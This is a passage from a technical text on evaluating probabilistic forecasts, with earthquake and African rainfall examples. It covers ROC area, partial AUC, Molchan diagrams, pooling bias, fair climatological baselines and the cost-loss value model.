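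The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the area between the curve and the diagonal is AUC − 0.5. Since the horizontal axis has a length of 1, this area is also the average height of the curve above the diagonal:

AUC − 0.5 = ∫₀¹ (H − F) dF = average PSS.

For the earthquake map, the average PSS is 0.275, little more than half the highest PSS. The average gives equal weight to all values of F from 0 to 1, including those at which more than half the quiet cells are under alarm. Users might never choose the thresholds that produce those values.

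Putting the AUC into the usual skill formula, with 0.5 as the reference and 1 as perfection, gives the ROC skill score:

(AUC − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 2·AUC − 1.

The map's ROC skill score is 0.551. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) calls this quantity the Gini coefficient, and other sources call it Somers' D. The score compares the map with random ranking, not with a mean-based map.

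For a yes-or-no forecast the curve has only one point between its two ends, and the area is

FH/2 + (1 − F)(H + 1)/2 = (1 + H − F)/2 = (1 + PSS)/2.

Finley's tornado forecasts, with a PSS of 0.523, therefore have an AUC of 0.761. This AUC gives no information beyond the PSS, because each can be calculated from the other. The formula also gives the area a forecast loses when it is reduced to a single threshold. The earthquake map's AUC falls from 0.775 to 0.753 with a single threshold at the top 200 cells, and to 0.677 with one at the top 50, so it is unfair to compare one forecast's full curve with another's single point.

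### Partial area and the "Pierce function"

Users who can't afford many false alarms care only about the left side of the curve. They can choose a limit F_max and measure the partial area,

A = ∫ H dF, from F = 0 to F = F_max.

Robin and colleagues calculate the partial area with the same trapezoids, cutting the last one off at F_max. The earthquake map's curve passes through its second point at F = 0.195 and reaches a height of 0.702 at F = 0.2. If F_max is 0.2, the partial area is 0.0093 + 0.0817 + 0.0035 = 0.0945.

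That number looks small because even a perfect forecast could only reach 0.2. Random alarms would get F_max²/2, the area of the triangle under the diagonal, which is 0.02. Holliday and colleagues subtract this triangle and call the result the "Pierce function", with the usual misspelling:

Ψ = ∫ (H − F) dF, from 0 to F_max, = A − F_max²/2.

For the map, Ψ is 0.0945 − 0.02, or 0.0745. Dividing by F_max gives the average PSS over the range, 0.37. When F_max = 1, Ψ is AUC − 0.5. The triangle's area depends only on F_max, so subtracting it does not affect a comparison of two forecasts over the same range.

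A partial area can also be interpreted in terms of pairs, though less simply. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* expresses it as the probability that a random event outranks a random non-event and that the non-event is in the chosen range. Dividing by F_max gives the probability that a random event outranks a non-event drawn at random from the highest-ranked fraction F_max of non-events. For the earthquake map, a random earthquake cell outranks a random cell from the highest-ranked fifth of quiet cells about 47% of the time, compared with 10% under random ranking.

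Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, object that the partial area uses all the events but only some of the non-events. They propose averaging it with a second area, measured horizontally over a range of H. The average treats events and non-events symmetrically, but someone who only needs to limit the number of false alarms may prefer the simpler measure, which has that limit built in.

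McClish's standardization puts partial areas back on the familiar scale, with 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfection:

standardized area = ½ [1 + Ψ/(F_max − F_max²/2)].

Robin and colleagues applied the partial area to data from 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. They set F_max to 0.1 because they wanted a test that rarely gave false alarms. An established neurological scale predicted poor outcomes best, with a partial area of 0.031, or 0.637 when standardized. The earthquake map's standardized area at F_max = 0.2 is 0.707.

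### Where to stop

The choice of F_max can change the result, so it needs a reason. Holliday and colleagues set it where the slope of the curve, dH/dF, falls to 1, the slope of the diagonal. For their California forecasts, this was at an F of about 0.2. Putting more cells under alarm raises H faster than F up to that point, but beyond it the additional cells do worse than cells picked at random.

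The PSS peaks at the same place on a smooth concave curve, meaning one whose slope only decreases from left to right. The slope of H − F is dH/dF − 1, which is positive before the stopping point, zero there and negative afterwards. Ψ keeps growing past that point as long as the curve is above the diagonal, even while the curve is getting closer to it.

On a curve made of straight lines, the slope of each line is the level's share of all events divided by its share of all non-events. Marzban identifies this slope as the likelihood ratio. If a fraction q of the cells in a level have an event and the base rate is s, the slope equals

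[q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − s)/s].

| Level | Earthquake cells | Event frequency q | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4 | 8% | 8.6 |
| Next 150 | 3 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Remaining 800 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.37 |

The slope is 1 when q equals s, so the stopping rule amounts to raising an alarm wherever the event's probability exceeds its base rate. The map's ROC slope drops from 2.0 to 0.37 at F = 0.195, where its PSS is highest.

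Marzban warns against treating a slope of 1 as the best threshold for everyone. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the right slope is (1 − s)/s, which is 99 for the earthquake map. None of the map's levels is that steep, so a user who considers the two errors equally harmful should never raise an alarm. A slope of 1 suits this map only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule has other weaknesses as a way to choose F_max. Two forecasts generally reach a slope of 1 at different places, so a fair comparison needs one limit for both. The stopping point also depends on the test results, and with 10 events it can move a lot if one earthquake happens in a different cell. Holliday and colleagues justify the rule by noting that H always increases with F, but a rising curve can have a slope of 1 in several places unless it is strictly concave.

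### Changes that leave the curve alone

As in the example of the ten districts, relabelling the forecast values while keeping their order does not change the curve. If someone labelled the earthquake map's three levels 90%, 50% and 10%, those probabilities would imply 200 earthquake cells, twenty times the actual number, but the AUC would still be 0.775.

Changing the proportion of events does not affect the curve either, provided that forecast values for events and for non-events each keep the same distribution. If the map had ten times as many quiet cells, spread over the levels in the same proportions, H and F would not change. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the marked points, the base rate and the overall distribution of forecast values together determine the full relationship between forecasts and outcomes. The curve therefore leaves out only the base rate and the distribution of forecast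 values.

The curve therefore often can't distinguish between models. Baddeley and colleagues point out that if a model uses a single explanatory variable, such as distance to a fault, every formula in which the probability falls with distance gives the same curve. In that case, a high AUC supports the choice of variable but not the choice of formula.

The same limitation matters when forecasters correct their probabilities. Gneiting, Vogel and Walz (2019), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, compared rainfall forecasts for the West Sahel during the 2014 monsoon. The raw European forecasts had an AUC of 0.77, and two versions statistically corrected for calibration had 0.76 and 0.75. Such corrections can slightly change the order of cases, so the AUC can fall a little even when the probabilities become more trustworthy. A mean-based baseline that used only climatology had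 an AUC of 0.71, only 0.06 below the raw forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues recommend publishing a calibration plot next to every ROC curve for probabilities.

### Dents and the concave hull

A ROC curve drawn from real data usually has dents, where it becomes steeper again after flattening out. A dent means events were more frequent at some lower forecast values than at higher ones. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a ROC curve is concave, with no dents, exactly when the probability of an event never falls as the forecast value rises.

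They illustrate this with twelve cases, six of them events, and seven distinct forecast values. From the lowest forecast to the highest, the event frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The single event at the second-lowest value causes the dent in the ROC curve. The AUC is 28/36, or 0.778.

The concave hull is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the original, so it replaces each dent with a straight line. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it by merging neighbouring values whose event frequencies are in the wrong order. In the example, it merges the second-lowest value (one event in one case) with the third (none in two), giving both a frequency of 1/3. The frequencies are then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, and the AUC rises to 29/36, or 0.806.

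Whether to use the hull depends on what caused the dents. They often arise by chance, particularly when there are few events. Each earthquake on the 1,000-cell map moves H by 0.1, so a finer ranking of the cells would almost certainly produce dents even if the true risk rose steadily with past activity. If there was good reason before the test to expect such a steady rise, the hull is a sensible estimate. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) reports numerical checks that, under that assumption, the pooling algorithm gives the maximum likelihood curve. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) proves that if the true curve is concave, the hull is at least as close to it as the raw curve is, by a standard measure of distance.

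Other dents are real, as when Baddeley and colleagues ranked the rainforest squares by elevation and got an S-shaped curve with an AUC of 0.51. The curve was shallow at both ends and steep in the middle because trees were most common at middling elevations. Elevation may therefore be informative, even though ranking higher squares first is almost useless. Taking the hull would hide this pattern, so it is better to change the forecast so that middling elevations rank highest. Marzban describes another case, in which the forecast values for events and non-events follow normal distributions with unequal spreads. The curve then always crosses the diagonal once between its ends, though often too close to a corner to notice.

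Pic and colleagues take the hull of every curve before comparing forecasts, to measure what a user could achieve with each forecast after the best possible relabelling. It is essential to treat all the forecasts alike, because the hull never reduces the area and taking it for only some forecasts could favour them. In the West Sahel comparison, with 5,449 cases, the hull raised the area from 0.71 to 0.72 for the climatology forecast and from 0.75 to 0.76 for one of the corrected forecasts. The areas for the other two forecasts were unchanged to two decimals.

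Part of this gain in AUC can come from fitting noise, because the pooling uses the test outcomes to decide which values to merge. Gneiting and colleagues call the gain a "free lunch", which is too generous when events are few. The hull never falls below the diagonal, so its area is at least 0.5 even for a worthless forecast. Over many test periods, such a forecast would have an average raw AUC of 0.5 but an average hull area above 0.5. Forecasters can avoid this bias by using an earlier period to decide which values to merge, then drawing the curve for the test period without removing any remaining dents.

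## Choosing the test region and building the mean-based baseline

Forecasting the same rate for every case gives an AUC of 0.5, but forecasting each place's own average usually gives a higher AUC, as in the earlier example of Finley's districts. An AUC above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a forecast contains any information beyond those averages.

Suppose a test covers two regions with 1,000 cases each. Events happen in 10% of cases in region 1 and 1% in region 2, and the forecaster always gives those probabilities. Only a threshold between 1% and 10% separates the cases, and it produces an alarm for every case in region 1 and none in region 2.

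| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Non-events | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Hits | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.909 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.476 |
| PSS | 0 | 0 | 0.433 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.716 |

The forecaster has no skill inside either region, yet the pooled PSS is 0.433, not far below Finley's 0.523.

The pooled AUC is calculated from 110 × 1,890 = 207,900 pairs of an event and a non-event. In 99,900 of these pairs, both cases come from the same region and the forecasts tie. In the other 108,000, the cases come from different regions, and the forecaster gets 99,000 of them right just by ranking region 1 first.

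A second forecaster might know nothing about the regional averages but be able to tell dangerous days from quiet ones, ranking an event above a non-event 70% of the time, whichever regions the two cases come from. This forecaster's pooled AUC is 0.70, slightly below the 0.716 of the first forecaster, who knows only the averages. Within each region, however, the second forecaster's AUC is 0.70 and the first's is 0.5. Which forecaster is better depends on whether the user needs to know where or when events happen.

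### Two islands where forecasting is impossible

*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) brought this problem to the attention of weather forecasters. Hamill had earlier published a ROC curve for wind speed forecasts five days ahead that looked much better than experience suggested it should. To find out why, he and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. The daily maximum temperature varies at random around +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts are random draws from each island's climate, and the event is a maximum temperature above zero.

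Such forecasts should have no skill, and they have none when α is zero. But the ROC skill score (2·AUC − 1) rises as the islands' climates become more different. At α = 1, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, which gives a ROC skill score of about 0.68. Two other common measures also rose with α in the simulation. When α is large, good and mediocre forecasts all score close to 1, so it is hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement.

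Pooling can also give one place far more weight than another. In a second simulation, the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts were worthless on island 1 and good on island 2. Hamill and Juras scored them with the equitable threat score, which is

(a − a_r)/(a + b + c − a_r),

where a_r is the number of hits expected from random alarms. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the pooled score was 0.19, roughly midway between the islands' separate scores of 0.00 and 0.42. When island 2's temperatures varied three times as much, the event happened there on 26% of days. Island 2 then supplied 98% of the hits, and the pooled score of 0.50 was close to its own score of 0.53.

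The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States. The equitable threat score was about 0.415 when they pooled all grid points in one table. It fell to about 0.28 when they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the results. Most of the country had scores well below the pooled score.

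Hamill and Juras advise against pooling because the local climate is a hidden variable that leads people to see skill where there is none. They accept that the arithmetic is legitimate if pooling is taken to measure skill against a different climatology, the mixture of all the places together. In 1954 the statistician W. G. Cochran gave the same advice about merging two-by-two tables, writing that if the event's probability varies from table to table, "this procedure should not be used".

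Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to group places with similar base rates, score each group separately, and average the scores, weighted by the number of cases. In the two-region example this gives a PSS of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, as it should. The drawback is noise, since Region 2 would have half the weight in the average although its score rests on only 10 events.

Another remedy is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as rain above the local 90th percentile. This removes the inflation, but it also changes what the forecasts are tested on. In a dry place, the wettest tenth of days may bring only a few millimetres, which matters little to someone worried about floods.

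Neither remedy suits a map that ranks places for the next ten years. Each cell supplies only one case, so cells can't be scored individually, and differences between places are what the map is meant to predict. The alternative is to keep the pooled score and compare it with that of a mean-based map instead of with the diagonal.

### Cells where nothing ever happens

The choice of test region can change a score even when the alarms stay the same. On the 1,000-cell earthquake map, an alarm in the 200 most active cells had 7 hits and 193 false alarms, for a PSS of 0.505. Adding 9,000 cells where earthquakes never happen, with no alarms in them, increases the number of quiet cells from 990 to 9,990. The 193 false alarms are then a smaller share of the quiet cells, so F falls from 0.195 to 0.019 and the PSS rises to 0.681.

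The AUC also rises, from 0.775 to 0.978, if the map ranks the new cells below all the old ones, because every earthquake cell then outranks every new cell. The best threshold moves too, because the base rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. Even the least active of the map's three levels had earthquakes in 0.4% of its cells, so the PSS is now highest with all 1,000 original cells under alarm. The PSS of that alarm rises from zero in the original test to 0.901 in the extended one.

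Adding empty cells also shrinks the differences in AUC between forecasts. A second map with an AUC of 0.675 on the original cells would score 0.968 on the extended region if it too ranked the new cells last. The gap between the two maps would shrink from 0.10 to 0.01, even though neither map had changed.

No region size is neutral, but some are easier to defend than others. The region should contain the places for which someone might reasonably want a forecast, and the rule for choosing them should not use the test outcomes. For example, the rule can include all cells with at least one small earthquake in the past record, but it should not drop cells because they stayed quiet during the test. If the boundary is debatable, the comparison should be repeated with a narrower and a wider region. A mean-based baseline usually gains from empty cells too, so it is a safer reference for judging a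 candidate forecast than the ROC diagonal.

### Steps for a fair baseline

A crude baseline makes every candidate forecast look good, and one that contains information from the test period can make a useful forecast look worthless. The following steps avoid most of these problems.

1. Fix the region, the cells, the period and the definition of the event, and use the same ones for the baseline and the candidate.
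2. Calculate the averages from data that end before the test begins. Hamill and Juras warn that a climatology taken from the test data resembles the outcomes too closely, so the candidate's skill comes out too low. If the record is too short to spare any years, leave out each year in turn and forecast it from the others.
3. Give both forecasts the same information cut-off. If the candidate can use yesterday's observations, the baseline's averages may include them too.
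4. Make the averages as local and as seasonal as the data allow.
5. Use enough years to make the averages stable.
6. Smooth the averages so that places with no recorded events do not all have a rate of zero.
7. Score the baseline with the same program as the candidate, preferably before anyone has seen the candidate's results. Hamill and Juras recommend checking first that climatological forecasts score zero wherever they should.

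Steps 4 and 5 pull against each other, because finer averages leave fewer observations for each one. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), shows how much this matters. If an event has probability p, a forecaster who knows p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). One who estimates p from N independent past cases has an expected score of

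p(1 − p)(1 + 1/N).

The penalty is about 3% with 30 past cases and less than 1% with 150. In *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017) increased the number of cases from 30 to 150 by widening the window. To forecast rain at an African weather station on a given date, they used observations from that date and the two days on either side in each of the previous 30 years. This gave better forecasts than using the single date. The true gain is smaller than the formula implies because neighbouring days are not fully independent. The rainy season changes little in two days, but a window of two months would have blurred its start and end.

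Using more years does not always improve the baseline. If the climate or the observing network has changed, old records can bias the average, and a shorter recent period may forecast better. Forecasters can choose the length by trying several on the early part of the past record and checking them on the later part, without using the test period.

Empty cells need two kinds of smoothing. If a cell had k events in N years and the region's mean rate is r events per cell per year, a simple estimate is

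(k + m·r)/(N + m),

which mixes the cell's own record with m imaginary years at the regional rate. With N = 40, m = 10 and r = 0.02, a cell with no events gets a rate of 0.004 a year instead of zero, and a cell with two events gets 0.044 instead of 0.05. This prevents impossible forecasts but leaves all the empty cells tied, so the ROC curve does not change. To separate them, the forecaster can spread each past event over the surrounding cells, with less weight further away. An empty cell beside an active fault then ranks above one in a quiet plain. Without this second step, a candidate with finer distinctions would have an easy advantage.

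The cut-off in step 3 can be hard to respect in practice. In *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation*, Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) gave their statistical models weather conditions from six hours before each forecast period began, but took them from a reconstruction of past weather that is not available in real time. They expect that using the data a forecaster would have had makes little difference. This is plausible, but it is still an assumption that favours the candidates.

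### Rainfall forecasts in tropical Africa

Rainfall in northern tropical Africa is a good example of how hard a local baseline can be to beat. Vogel and colleagues tested nine global forecasting systems there over the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014, using 132 rain gauges. Each system was an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions or physics, and the probability of rain was the share of runs that had rain. For one-day forecasts of more than 0.2 mm, the leading system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had these Brier scores (lower is better):

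| | West Sahel | East Sahel | Guinea Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Climatology | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| ECMWF after statistical correction | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the raw ensemble did worse than that in all three regions. It forecast rain too often and with too much confidence. On the Guinea Coast in 2014, more than half of the observed amounts were lower than every run in the ensemble. The corrected forecasts in the table come from the better of two statistical methods, which used the previous 20 days of errors. These forecasts were well calibrated but only slightly better than climatology.

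The other eight systems also did worse than climatology before correction. The results were broadly the same for five-day totals and for averages over larger areas. Vogel and colleagues suspect the cause is the models' treatment of convection, since large storm systems bring most of the region's rain and global models cannot represent them in detail.

By ROC area (AUC), however, the raw ensemble beats climatology. For the West Sahel in 2014, *Evaluating Classifier Performance* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.77 for the ensemble and 0.72 for climatology, slightly above the 0.71 quoted earlier. Someone using only AUC would have chosen the ensemble, while someone using only the Brier score would have missed that it contained useful information.

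Later systems have done better. Walz and colleagues describe a fairly simple statistical model that forecasts rain from where it fell on previous days. It beat both climatology and the weather models during the West African summer monsoon, because rain systems there tend to travel in regular patterns. Their own neural network, tested on 2011 to 2019, clearly beat a monthly climatology and the ECMWF forecasts, raw or corrected, at predicting whether it would rain and how much. A monthly climatology is a coarser baseline than Vogel and colleagues' five-day window, so the two studies' margins are not directly comparable.

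In 2024, *Machine learning models for daily rainfall forecasting in Northern Tropical Africa* listed the skill of the new global AI weather models in the region as an open question. Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) have since compared three of these models (GraphCast, GenCast and FGN) with the ECMWF ensemble over all of Africa, in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*. They recalibrated all four systems in the same way and scored the forecasts with a measure that extends the Brier score to all rainfall amounts. In places and months averaging at least 1 mm of rain a day, all four generally beat climatology, and the AI models did better than ECMWF. Where the difference was statistically significant, the median gain over ECMWF was about 5%.

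June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa, remains the hardest time to forecast. ECMWF's advantage over climatology disappeared at five to seven days ahead. Nath and colleagues used three rainfall datasets as the truth. The AI models lost their advantage at seven days against two of them and kept it against the third. These results may slightly overstate the AI models' skill, since their developers had fine-tuned them on data up to 2022 and the test began in 2020.

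Nath and colleagues separated wet areas from dry ones because small errors in deserts can make a forecast look better than it is. But with one of the three datasets, the dry areas made most of the models look worse. Every model except GraphCast did worse than climatology over the whole continent, while all of them beat it in the wet areas. That dataset records exactly zero rain wherever the long-term average is zero, so any rain a model forecasts there, even a trace, counts as an error. Nath and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the result, but they cannot rule out that the models really do produce too much light rain.

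### The Molchan diagram

Seismologists often use a different plot, the Molchan diagram. Its vertical axis is the miss rate, ν = 1 − H, and its horizontal axis is the alarm fraction, τ, which is the share of space and time under alarm. The curve starts at the top left, with no alarms and every event missed, and falls to the bottom right, with alarms everywhere and no misses. A good forecast's curve drops quickly towards the bottom left corner.

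If all cells count equally, this is nearly the ROC curve upside down. The alarm fraction includes the cells with hits as well as those with false alarms, so τ = sH + (1 − s)F. It follows that

1 − (ν + τ) = H − τ = (1 − s)(H − F) = (1 − s) × PSS.

With 200 of the 1,000 cells under alarm, H − τ is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, while the PSS is 0.505. The difference shrinks as events become rarer. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, identifies 1 − (ν + τ) with the Hanssen-Kuipers score, another name for the PSS.

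The main advantage of the diagram is that the horizontal axis can weight cells instead of just counting them, for example by the number of events the baseline predicts in each. If the baseline predicts that a share w of all events will fall in a cell, an alarm there uses up w of the alarm space. An alarm in a very active cell therefore uses up more of the alarm space than one in a quiet cell.

With these weights, the baseline itself falls on the diagonal. Suppose that past earthquakes on the 1,000-cell map were 40% in the top 50 cells, 30% in the next 150 and 30% in the remaining 800, the same proportions as in the test. An alarm in the top 50 cells catches 40% of the earthquakes and uses 40% of the weighted space. A rival puts 100 cells under alarm, of which 10 are from the top level, 30 from the middle and 60 from the bottom, and also catches four of the ten earthquakes. Its weighted alarm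 fraction is

10 × 0.4/50 + 30 × 0.3/150 + 60 × 0.3/800 = 0.1625.

| | Baseline's top 50 cells | Rival's 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of cells under alarm | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of expected events under alarm | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| H minus share of cells | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| H minus share of expected events | 0 | 0.24 |

The baseline looks slightly better when alarms are measured by share of cells, because it caught the same number of earthquakes with half as many alarms. But when alarms are measured by share of expected events, only the rival shows any skill, because it caught four earthquakes in places where the baseline forecast 1.6. With so few events, that difference could easily be luck, but it is the right one to test to find out what the rival adds to the averages.

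Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, recommend 1 − (ν + τ) with these weights as a measure of efficiency. It is the share of events caught minus the share that the same alarms would have caught by chance, given the local rates. It also avoids the problem of pooled climates, because the overall efficiency is an average of the regional efficiencies, weighted by expected number of events. In the two-region example, an alarm throughout region 1 has a miss rate of 10/110 and a weighted alarm fraction of 100/110. These add to 1, so the efficiency is zero, although the pooled PSS was 0.433. This average gives region 1 ten times as much weight as region 2, whereas Hamill and Juras's average, weighted by cases, gives them equal weight.

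Molchan proves that no other weights put every forecast based only on local averages on the diagonal. With area as the weight, such forecasts can lie far below it, and can come close to the corner representing a perfect forecast if most events happen in a small part of the region. His example is the relative intensity (RI) map, a mean-based earthquake forecast that ranks places by how many earthquakes they have had. A curve well below the diagonal of an area-weighted diagram may therefore show only that earthquakes cluster in space.

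Some researchers prefer to weight by area because local earthquake rates are hard to estimate. Molchan calls this justification illusory. To judge whether an area-weighted curve is impressive, one has to know how low the curve of a forecast based only on averages could go, and that also requires the local rates.

The rates are still uncertain, and errors in them carry over into the diagram. In the published version of his paper, Molchan (2010) works out how far the diagonal could be off. If p̂ᵢ is the estimated share of events in cell i and pᵢ the true share, let q be an upper limit on the sum of (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ over all cells. An alarm with an estimated share y of expected events can then have a true share of at most

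y + √(q·y(1 − y)),

as long as y(1 + q) is no more than 1. For the rival's alarm, with y = 0.1625, a q of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.28. Its hit rate of 0.40 would still be above what averages alone could explain in the long run. With a q of 0.5, the limit would be 0.42 and the apparent skill could be entirely due to errors in the baseline.

A more basic problem is that cells with a baseline rate of zero have no weight, so a forecaster could put all of them under alarm without adding to the weighted space under alarm, and still get credit for any earthquakes that happened there. Smoothing the baseline prevents this.

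The weights also change which places should come first. Molchan shows that the best order for the weighted diagram is by probability gain, which is the candidate's rate divided by the baseline's. Suppose the baseline gives one cell an 8% chance of an earthquake and another 0.1%, and the candidate gives them 9% and 1%. The second cell should come first in the weighted diagram, since its gain is 10 and the first cell's is only about 1.1. A town deciding where to strengthen buildings should still start with the first cell, because an earthquake is more likely there. The weighted diagram therefore helps test whether a candidate adds information to the baseline, but it shouldn't be used to decide where the danger is greatest.

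### The area skill score

Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, summarise the whole Molchan diagram with the area skill score, which is the area above the curve. A perfect forecast scores 1, and random alarms score 0.5 on average. They define the score relative to a reference model, which supplies the weights for the horizontal axis.

If the reference is a uniform rate, so that all cells have equal weight, the score is almost the same as the AUC:

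area skill score = s/2 + (1 − s) × AUC.

For the 1,000-cell map this is 0.7725, compared with an AUC of 0.7753. If the reference is the map's own past rates, in the proportions assumed above, the score is exactly 0.5. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) notes in its review of the field that both kinds of reference are in use. An area skill score of 0.77 could therefore mean a large improvement on past averages or none, so it is of little use unless the reference is also stated.

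Molchan doubts that the area is much more stable than a single-threshold score when events are few, though researchers sometimes prefer it because it seems more stable. Let D be the largest value of 1 − (ν + τ) on the curve, and rescale the area skill score so that random alarms score 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. If the curve is convex, the rescaled score lies between D and D(2 − D), and D(3 − D)/2 is within 1/8 of it. The area therefore depends heavily on D, which can change a lot when a single earthquake happens in a different cell.

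## Comparing two forecasts by score, area and cost

Once a baseline and a candidate have scores on the same cases, the simplest comparison is to subtract one from the other. For the Peirce skill score (PSS) and the area under the ROC curve, the differences are

ΔPSS = PSS of baseline − PSS of candidate,

ΔA = ∫ (H of baseline − H of candidate) dF, from F = 0 to F_max.

Both are positive when the baseline performs better. Dividing ΔA by F_max gives the average gap between the two hit rates over the range, which is easier to picture than an area.

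ΔPSS depends on the two alarm thresholds, so a report of ΔPSS should state both. Using the same probability threshold for both forecasts is not always fair, because one forecaster may give 30% where another gives 10% for the same level of risk. Maps are usually compared with the same number of cells under alarm. Each extra hit then means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm, so the map with more hits scores higher on the PSS, the Heidke score and accuracy.

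Suppose a new forecast ranks the same 1,000 cells as the mean-based map, also in groups of 50, 150 and 800. Five of the ten earthquakes occur in its top 50 cells, but only six occur in its top 200.

| Cells under alarm | Baseline hits | Rival hits | Baseline PSS | Rival PSS | ΔPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 4 | 5 | 0.354 | 0.455 | −0.101 |
| Top 200 | 7 | 6 | 0.505 | 0.404 | +0.101 |

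The rival forecast is better at picking out the few most dangerous cells but worse when the selection covers a fifth of the map. Each result depends on a single earthquake, so chance could easily explain both.

### One range for both areas

The "Pierce function" Ψ subtracts the triangle under the diagonal from each area. This does not change ΔA if both forecasts have the same F_max. If their limits F₁ and F₂ differ, the triangles differ in area by (F₁² − F₂²)/2. The areas then also cover different ranges, which usually matters more.

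Stopping where the curve's slope falls to 1 can cause this problem. The baseline's slope stays above 1 until F = 0.195, but the rival's falls to 0.66 after its first group, at F = 0.045. If each map stops at its own limit, Ψ is 0.072 for the baseline and 0.010 for the rival, which makes the baseline seem seven times better. But the rival has the larger area if both maps stop at the same F, whether 0.045 or 0.195.

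Some comparisons use the ratio Ψ of baseline / Ψ of candidate instead of a difference. The ratio is above 1 exactly when ΔA is positive, but only if the candidate's Ψ is positive. For example, if the candidate's Ψ is −0.01, a baseline Ψ of −0.02 gives a ratio of 2 although the baseline is worse, and a baseline Ψ of 0.02 gives a ratio of −2 although the baseline is better. A trivial difference can also produce an enormous ratio when the candidate's Ψ is just above zero, and ΔA avoids both problems.

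### Crossing curves

The two maps' ROC curves cross at F = 0.121, where both have an H of 0.55. The rival has the higher H below that F and the baseline has the higher H above it, so the sign of ΔA depends on F_max.

| F_max | Baseline area | Rival area | ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0107 | 0.0136 | −0.0029 |
| 0.12 | 0.0442 | 0.0505 | −0.0063 |
| 0.20 | 0.0945 | 0.0966 | −0.0021 |
| 0.30 | 0.1666 | 0.1593 | +0.0073 |
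| 1 | 0.775 | 0.737 | +0.038 |

The difference in area changes sign at an F_max of about 0.22, well to the right of where the curves cross, because the baseline must first make up the area it lost before the crossing. At F_max = 0.2 the rival still has the larger area, although a user who put that much of the map under alarm would catch more earthquakes with the baseline.

An analyst who has seen the curves can therefore decide which forecast wins by choosing F_max. The limit should be fixed before the test, for a reason unrelated to the results. For example, if an emergency agency can prepare at most 5% of the map, F_max should be about 0.05.

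ROC curves often cross. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) points out that people mostly compare forecasts of similar quality, often successive versions of one method, and that similar curves are unlikely to stay in the same order along their whole length. It cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared several methods on ten datasets. A single method had the best curve throughout on only one of the ten.

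### Dominance

The choice is easier when the curves don't cross. One forecast dominates another if its ROC curve is on or above the other's everywhere. For any threshold on the lower curve, the upper curve has a point with the same F and at least as high an H. A user who switches to that point gets no more false alarms and no more misses, and so does no worse, however harmful each kind of error is. If the point is on a straight line between two thresholds, this holds on average for a user who chooses between them at random.

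The argument assumes that users choose their thresholds well. In the earlier example of ten districts, the forecaster who said 90% or 80% had a ROC curve that dominated that of the colleague who said 20% everywhere. But someone who acted on any probability above 50% would have been better off using the colleague's forecasts.

If the two forecasts' concave hulls cross, each forecast is better for some users. Finding out which users each one suits requires a model of their costs.

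### The cost-loss model

In the cost-loss model, a user can pay C before each possible event for protection that prevents the whole loss L the event would otherwise cause. A hit or a false alarm costs C, a miss costs L and a correct negative costs nothing. The user's cost-loss ratio is α = C/L, and protection lowers the expected cost when the probability of the event is greater than α. Compared with someone who has perfect forecasts, the user loses an extra C on each false alarm and an extra L − C on each miss.

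With s as the base rate, the average expense per case, in units of L, is

- α[sH + (1 − s)F] + s(1 − H) for a user who follows the forecast;
- min(α, s) for a user who knows only the base rate, and so either always protects (at a cost of α) or never does (at an average loss of s);
- αs for a user with perfect forecasts, who pays only before real events.

Relative value V is the saving over the user who knows only the base rate, as a share of the saving that perfect forecasts would bring. In *Predictability and economic value*, an ECMWF paper, the formula is

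V = [min(α, s) − Fα(1 − s) + Hs(1 − α) − s] / [min(α, s) − sα].

When α = s, the numerator is s(1 − s)(H − F) and the denominator is s(1 − s), so V is H − F, the PSS. For other users, the formula simplifies to

V = 1 − F − (1 − H) × [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − α)/α] when α is below s,

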